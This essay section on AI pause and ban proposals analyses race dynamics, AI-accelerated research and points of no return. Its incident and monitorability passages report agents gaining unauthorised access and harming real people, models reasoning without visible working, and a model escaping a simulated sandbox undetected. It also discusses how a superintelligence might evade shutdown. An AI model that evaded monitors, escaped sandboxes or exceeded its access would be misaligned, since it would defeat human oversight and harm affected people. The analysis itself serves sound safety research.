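The threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ operations, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that. The pause would therefore apply to work on systems much weaker than today's best, as its sponsors intend. Few people at the frontier could argue that they were under the threshold.

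The permanent ban is much less clear. In their summary, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Stan reports a stricter version, in which the system has to beat humans in most domains or tasks. Current models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the looser wording arguably covers products that millions use. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence usually means something far beyond these products, and beyond even an AI that equals human reasoning in general.

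A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It describes the feared outcome directly, and no current model obviously meets it. But nobody can test decisively whether a system has this ability, and a developer who discovered it by accident would do so too late to prevent the outcome.

The bill also has what amounts to an early-warning line. Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign for the new department to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. Putting the line before the grey zone is the right idea, but existing chatbots can deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would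 criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

Supporters could reply that today's models are dangerous enough to ban. That would be consistent, but they should then argue for it openly, because it is a larger request than a ban on superintelligence. If they don't want to ban today's models, they face the sorites problem again, because they need to say how much deception or self-modification is too much.

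### Fourteen days

Human embryos also develop without a sharp boundary, yet a limit on embryo research has lasted for decades. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what scientists should be free to do with embryos outside the body. The Warnock report of 1984 conceded that there is no single biological stage at which research has to stop, but it recommended a precise limit of 14 days after fertilisation to calm public anxiety.

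The 14-day limit has a biological basis. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about day 15, and from roughly then on an embryo can no longer split into twins. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days instead, when the nervous system begins to form. An American advisory board had already proposed 14 days in 1979, which may have helped make that number stand out. People can also count 14 days whether or not they think the primitive streak matters.

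Parliament made the limit law in 1990. Around a dozen countries eventually passed laws adopting it, and scientists elsewhere followed it as a guideline. For about 25 years the limit barely restricted their research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week.

In 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one in New York, grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the 14-day limit. Calls to reconsider the limit appeared almost immediately. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took longer experiments off its list of prohibited research. It still asked for public discussion first, and any experiment would need public support, permission under local law and a special review.

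National laws have proved more durable. Britain's limit, which only Parliament can change, was still 14 days at the end of 2024, although the British regulator had by then recommended extending it to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended the same in 2023.

Embryo research gives good support to the view that lines can hold. Scientists working with living embryos stopped at the limit despite strong professional reasons to continue. Where the limit may change, the change follows years of open debate and would set another definite limit, at 28 days. There is also reason to expect people to stop there, because researchers can study later stages in tissue from terminated pregnancies and so have less to gain from going further.

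A believer in slippery slopes can point out that the limit was safe while nobody could reach it, and that the main professional body dropped its flat prohibition five years after somebody did. Scientists can also now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm, and in 2023 one team made some that resembled an embryo at 14 days. A law about fertilised eggs may not cover them, much as a compute threshold may miss a model trained more efficiently.

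The years before 2016 are weak evidence for either side, because obeying the rule took no effort. The years since then have tested the laws, which have mostly held, although far less money is at stake than in AI. A limit on AI research would not have 25 easy years to become a tradition, because at 10²⁵ operations it would restrict work from the first day.

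## Competition and AI that speeds up AI research

Embryologists gave up some interesting research by ending their embryo experiments at 14 days, but an AI company that stops may lose its customers and its lead to a competitor that carries on. Most warnings about AI research rely on this competitive pressure and on the idea that AI will speed up its own development until nobody can keep up.

### A model of the race

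*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much caution n teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

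A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also has a cost, because the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be riskier by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

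s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take every precaution. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ = 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

Adding rivals makes each team less cautious because each becomes less likely to win. A team with four rivals will probably lose, and if it does, it won't be harmed by its own carelessness. But carelessness still improves its chances as much as it would against one rival.

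When everyone can see who is ahead, a smaller lead can make the race less safe. The leader always wins in this version of the model, but its safety level is only Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead in capability over the next team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 could be overtaken if the other team went just below 0.2. The other team would do so, because it would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the other team could catch up only by dropping every precaution and guaranteeing a disaster. Halving the lead to 0.15 would also halve the leader's safety.

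Adding teams can make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 4 and half enmity, the formula gives a 4.7% risk for two teams and 4.0% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues expect real teams to reach these levels gradually, as each trims its precautions a little in response to the others. This is a slippery slope driven by competition, but it has a floor. When μ = 1, two teams with full enmity stop cutting precautions at s = 0.5, because the danger added by cutting further would outweigh the added chance of winning.

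The result depends on strong assumptions: that only the first AI matters, that precautions always slow a team down, that no law or agreement binds anyone, and that the teams know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are.

High enmity may be the most doubtful assumption for AI. Someone who thinks a disaster would kill everyone should consider a rival's success much less bad than a disaster. If it is a tenth as bad, e is 0.1, and at μ = 1 even six teams would take every precaution. However, a team with no enmity might still take fewer precautions if it believed its rivals were careless, since its own victory would then prevent a worse risk. Coxon attributed this belief to Anthropic's staff. A laboratory can therefore race out of concern for safety, and that motive is harder to remove than greed.

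### Racing in 2026

Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that, four days after his essay, nobody involved had named an upcoming model that would be delayed because of it. About two weeks after the essay, Anthropic published the safety documentation for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was then preparing for what could be the biggest initial public offering ever.

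The race model predicts that even sincere executives will endorse a slowdown while continuing to race, although this looks hypocritical. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams can each expect a value of 0.25 from the race. If both took every precaution, each could expect 0.5. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement, but until they have one, each does better by racing. An insincere executive would also endorse a slowdown and keep racing, so the endorsements are weak evidence about anyone's motives.

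The companies' weakened safety policies are better evidence of competitive pressure, while Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against it. In the model, a company with a lead can take some precautions, but they are purely a handicap. Investors, however, welcomed this delay. Their reaction is a small piece of evidence that companies can compete on safety, in the "race to the top" that Amodei has long hoped for.

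Competition between countries adds a different kind of enmity. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that in mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline and Beijing supports global regulation, but neither limits anyone's research.

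American restrictions on selling chips to China could make the race safer or more dangerous, because they may increase both the American lead, Δ, and enmity, e. In an invented example, a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6. If restrictions raised the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5. Beijing's angry response to Amodei's essay suggests that the increase in enmity is real.

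### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Competition explains why developers keep going, but not why progress would accelerate. Whether it accelerates depends on the return on research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power.

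Suppose that AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling also made research 2^r times as fast. Therefore:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1 − r) × time for the previous doubling

If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this long:

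| Doubling of total research | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 39.0 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 15.1 years |
| Gain in software efficiency | 4,096-fold | 128-fold |

Doublings speed up only if r is above 1. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so even infinitely many would take less than four years in total. That can't literally happen, so some limit must eventually stop the process. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so software keeps improving but the feared explosion never comes.

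A laboratory that hands its research to AI gets a boost whatever r is, and r determines whether the boost grows or wears off. One year of fast progress therefore doesn't show that r is above 1. Estimating r would require data on how much research a laboratory did and how much efficiency it gained, and companies keep most of that data secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is some evidence for a high r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't estimate r from it.

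### How much AI already helps

The public accounts of 2026 measure how much AI speeds up research now, which is easier than measuring r but still not easy.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it adds that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Research output need not grow as much as code output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under a standard economic model, their research output is then multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. He got nearly the same answer when he varied how well coding can substitute for other work.

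However, AI may write longer code. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers the estimate to roughly 2. People also use AI to write code they would not otherwise have written, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5.

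Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, and by the autumn some informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. But people are bad at judging this. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

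A new controlled trial would be better than a survey, but METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so a trial without them would understate the gain.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI does. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. In February the figure had been below 1%. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate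 copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. No task type reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness. The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

The most direct evidence of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*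 (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But there were other good explanations in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the jump came from Anthropic's new model being about five times larger, and doubted that AI was yet making researchers productive enough to explain it. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered in late 2025.

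The assessment has two large limitations. The tests involve well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason when developers are competing, but the public can see only part of the evidence behind METR's judgement.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at research progress about twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk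 from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, which makes a threshold of 2 hard to defend.

### From a measured speed-up to a forecast

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that research labour must speed up around 10 times to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities grow partly because developers use more training compute, and AI hasn't sped up that growth, so software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Software research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important, labour must speed up by the square of the software figure, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the requirement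 further.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 covers only the gain from coding in spring 2026, while Cotra inferred hers from the total pace in autumn, after models had improved, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The staff's reports of a twelvefold gain agree with Cotra's figure, but such reports have misled people before.

The AI Futures Project used METR's findings to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had barely changed their forecasts. Then came Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, who estimated in November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is about what you get by crediting AI with 80% of METR's extra speed.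 They applied several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

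All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also mention a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can sustain itself without more hardware. The prediction therefore assumes that r is high enough and can't be used as evidence for it.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic. The February date is the least secure. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means trusting a small and unusual part of a model that has just failed. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. The group published quickly and admits there may be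 errors, though it doubts they would change the main conclusion.

If self-improvement accelerates, it will also intensify the race. In the r = 1.2 example, a three-month lead equals half a doubling of research at the start and almost two doublings by the tenth doubling. The leader could use some of that advantage to work on safety, but a company three months behind would have more reason to take risks early, before the gap becomes impossible to close.

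### The brakes

**Computing power** is the most serious obstacle to runaway self-improvement. Kwa uses a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same computers, researchers who work ten times as fast then produce only about 3.5 times as much. The shortage also raises the bar for r. If AI supplies the labour and computing power is fixed, self-improvement accelerates only if 0.55 × r is above 1, which means an r above about 1.8. An r of 1.2 would no longer be enough. (More efficient software may make experiments cheaper too, which would lower the bar again.)

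Computing power is tripling every year, by Kwa's figures, which on this formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without better AI. The formula also suggests that cutting research's share of a company's computing power from 64% to 15%, the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, would roughly halve the speed of that research.

Slow experiments are a related problem, because a training run that takes a month still takes a month when the person waiting for it thinks ten times as fast. AI can help by choosing better experiments or getting more out of small ones, but nobody knows how much. Kwa shows that Anthropic's code output could not have risen eightfold if the rest of a researcher's job were a strict bottleneck, but this result concerns how researchers divide their day, and a shortage of computers could still hold them up.

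The events of 2026 have weakened both objections but not refuted them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and progress sped up despite whatever limits Anthropic faced. But limits that allow progress to double in speed may still prevent a tenfold increase.

**Slow diffusion** is the objection that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that after a capability is invented, people still have to build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to do this with electricity. On this view, AI will change the world gradually, and societies will have time to adapt.

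Developments inside AI companies in 2026 have weakened this argument from slow adoption. In six months, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. A laboratory can use its models to build the next ones before hospitals or courts adopt them. Slow adoption elsewhere also offers little protection against a model that escapes and acts by itself, as in Ralston's chain.

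The argument still holds for most of the economy, so it still applies to warnings that people will gradually hand AI their medical, economic and political decisions. It also applies to the chip factories and power stations that AI research depends on, which nobody can build as fast as software improves. If r is too low for software to sustain its own acceleration, AI progress won't outpace the construction of those factories and power stations for long.

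## When it becomes too late: lost control and the value of waiting

Fast progress gives people less time to change course, but it is hard to say when that time would run out. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, called for a ban on superintelligence in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. He doesn't explain when it would be too late, or how anyone would recognise the moment.

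People who say it will be "too late" may mean that nobody will be able to stop the AI, that people could still switch it off but could no longer live without it, or that people will learn whether a step was a mistake only after taking it. Losing control is the clearest example of a point of no return, a stage after which those who took the first step can no longer prevent the feared outcome.

### Unable to do without it

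Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling and without any single transformative advance in AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible to whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses may fall behind.

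A country's reliance on AI can become dangerous to reverse before it becomes impossible to reverse. The country could switch off the AI that runs its payments and power grid, but once the staff who knew how to run them have retired, doing so might kill people. Later, those who want to reverse the change may no longer have the political power to do so, which would make it irreversible.

Dependence alone isn't a catastrophe, though. Hardly anyone could live without electricity now, and few people regret depending on it. Electricity has no goals, and its suppliers still need customers. The warning therefore holds only if AI, or the institutions that use it, would stop serving the people who depend on them.

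*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair because people losing their jobs and influence may vote, strike or sue long before they become powerless. The slow adoption of AI in most of the economy would give them time to do so. But they would need to see what was happening and accept being poorer than people in countries that carried on.

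A pause in AI research might do little about this danger, because companies could keep replacing workers with existing models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a route from widespread use of AI to people who have lost their jobs and can't afford basic necessities. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

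### Learning too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its consequences. By the time they know the consequences, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later, since their decisions will often be wrong.

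Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes a more drastic version of this argument in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause now.

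Browne contrasts superintelligence with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely before deciding to go ahead. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence.

Irving is probably right about the most important disagreement, how an AI would behave if it could defeat us, because tests on an AI that can't defeat us are only indirect evidence. Other disputes have been easier to settle. A few years ago, people could only speculate about whether AI would speed up AI research, and now they argue about how much it does.

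His 50% estimate is harder to defend. Unresolved debates justify uncertainty, but they don't make the two outcomes equally likely. Superforecasters know about the same debates and give far lower estimates.

Irving doesn't think it is too late to act. In an August 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he suggested that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly heads of laboratories and national leaders, could be enough to slow AI down. Reed summarises Irving's view as being that the right time to slow down was "sometime in the past", but that the useful answer is "now".

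### The incidents of 2026

The public evidence on whether people can still stop AI comes mostly from incidents and safety reviews. The best-known incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he was alarmed by the attacks on unrelated systems and by how some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

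The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended, but not that people are unable to stop such a group. Amodei's forecast of much worse damage within 6 to 12 months assumes that agents will become more capable while remaining about as misaligned, which may happen but does not follow from the incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents are weaker evidence of defiance than they first appear, because the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

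The delay in finding them is more worrying. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but nobody knew to respond to it until August, when Anthropic found it in transcripts that the earlier search had missed. A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They were much less confident in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently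 ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This suggests that the July models had not passed a point of no return. It also partly supports the slippery-slope argument, because safety that depends on models' limited abilities declines as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve enough to replace it. The review is limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

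No one knows how quickly the margin is shrinking, either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If so, the margin could disappear between one model and the next rather than shrinking gradually.

### Can people still see what AI is doing?

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions, and sometimes also the reasoning the second model writes down before acting. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

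In May 2026 the institute warned that this was likely to get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported in December that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some of them faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the main results:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
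- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

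The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. Refusals are only partly reassuring, because a model that refuses an instruction to escape might still try to escape without one.

These tests don't show that people have lost control. The escapes were simulated, the researchers had turned the model's safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A newer model from an undisclosed developer scored 32%, so the trend isn't perfectly steady. The models were also following explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models hide things in ordinary use.

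They do support a premise that Ralston left out, that nobody can locate the grey zone in advance. If models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, their written reasoning, one of the best available warning signs, is becoming less reliable, and people could pass a point of no return without noticing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight matters more, since nobody has solved alignment.

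### The checkpoints objection

Many people think these fears overlook how many chances there will be to stop. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect several versions of this objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is the shortest: if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, don't build one. Blake Richards and co-authors argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and so would have a reason to keep us alive. To do without us it would need a fully automated economy, which is far off, and people could change their minds at many stages on the way. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. (He has since become more worried, though mainly about malicious use.)

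Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as building it, giving up control of its resources, automating the economy and giving it access to weapons.
2. At each checkpoint, people can intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe.

The conclusion is only that people *can* prevent it, just as Alice could have stopped after her first dose of heroin. If people had an even and independent chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time. But competition threatens every checkpoint at once, which makes missing all five much more likely.

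Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the later checkpoints would work. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. It would also prepare for attempts to switch it off. This is a strong reply to Schmidt but a weaker one to Richards, because an AI couldn't get a chip factory by copying itself, and it might lose its power supply if it killed everyone too early. Such an AI would have a reason to cooperate until it no longer needed us. That would leave people time to act if they could see what it was planning, so the disagreement again depends on monitoring.

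The remaining checkpoint is Pinker's, which is to not build the system. To use it, developers have to recognise a dangerous system before they build it and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers will do either. New abilities are hard to predict, and no laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when there was less money to lose.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. During one of AISI's security tests, AI agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest security tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring, reconsidered how it designs tests, and then resumed most of the work. This is how a checkpoint should work, but a public institute loses much less by pausing some tests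 than a company loses by pausing its next model. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better example, though it was short.

OpenAI may have weakened a checkpoint. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. Shortly before, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous category in its rules. Bilge was writing for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and other OpenAI staff could still do the team's work. But the checkpoints objection assumes that somebody will check the models, and that person needs the authority to stop one.

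### What waiting is worth

In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions about developing natural areas. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but can't get the valley back after flooding it. If people may learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, because they can still use what they learn.

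Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. It brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and waiting brings a loss of 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, then know whether it is dangerous | 0.95 × 10 − 1 | 8.5 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 4.5 − 1 | 3.5 |

Proceeding now is worth 4.5 on average, which is better than nothing. If waiting reveals whether the system is safe, developers can proceed only if it is, which is worth nearly twice as much. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble later and have lost 1 by waiting. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of learning the answer is more than one in five. This calculation compares only averages, so it doesn't assume that developers are unusually cautious.

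Waiting can also help if the resulting test is imperfect. If the test catches 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, waiting for it is worth 5.55, which is still better than proceeding. If it catches only 30% of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 4.05, and developers would do better to proceed. AISI's findings are also relevant, because a pause may yield less information if it comes after models have become better at hiding what they can do.

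The result also depends on the loss being irreversible. If developers could notice a dangerous system early and shut it down after losing 5 instead of 100, proceeding would be worth 9.25, more than waiting for perfect knowledge. Trying the system out would then be the best way to learn about it. People who trust the checkpoints in effect assume a loss of 5, while people who fear a point of no return assume a loss of 100, so they could agree on the 5% probability and still disagree about what to do.

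At Irving's 50%, proceeding is worth −45, so he can reject it without counting the value of waiting. But if nobody can settle the important disagreements in time, it is unclear when a pause should end. His best answer would be that a pause can make AI safer without revealing who was right. In the original example, waiting until better methods had cut the danger from 5% to 2% would be worth 6.8, even if nobody ever learned whether a particular system was dangerous. Starting from 50%, the methods would have to bring the danger below about 9% before proceeding made sense.

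These figures are invented and describe a single decision-maker. A company that waits while its rivals proceed may bear the drawbacks of waiting without avoiding the loss. The example also assumes that people who wait can go ahead later, which opponents of a pause often deny.

### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei argues that the pause proposed in 2023 would have taught developers little. The question, he writes, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his example, developers would have ended up with 3.5 instead of 4.5. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

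He is right that the timing of a pause matters. If a six-month pause in 2023 had merely delayed every later model by six months, researchers would have had no more time to study the models of 2026 than they have now. A pause is most useful when models are capable enough for researchers to learn from but too weak to cause a disaster.

His argument doesn't cover everything people can do with time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates three things that make AI development safer: progress on safety methods, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Better models help a great deal with the first two but much less with restraint, which depends on laws, inspectors and agreements. In 2023, companies could already have given outside evaluators the access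 Amodei now proposes. The open letter had asked laboratories to spend the pause developing shared safety protocols, checked by independent experts.

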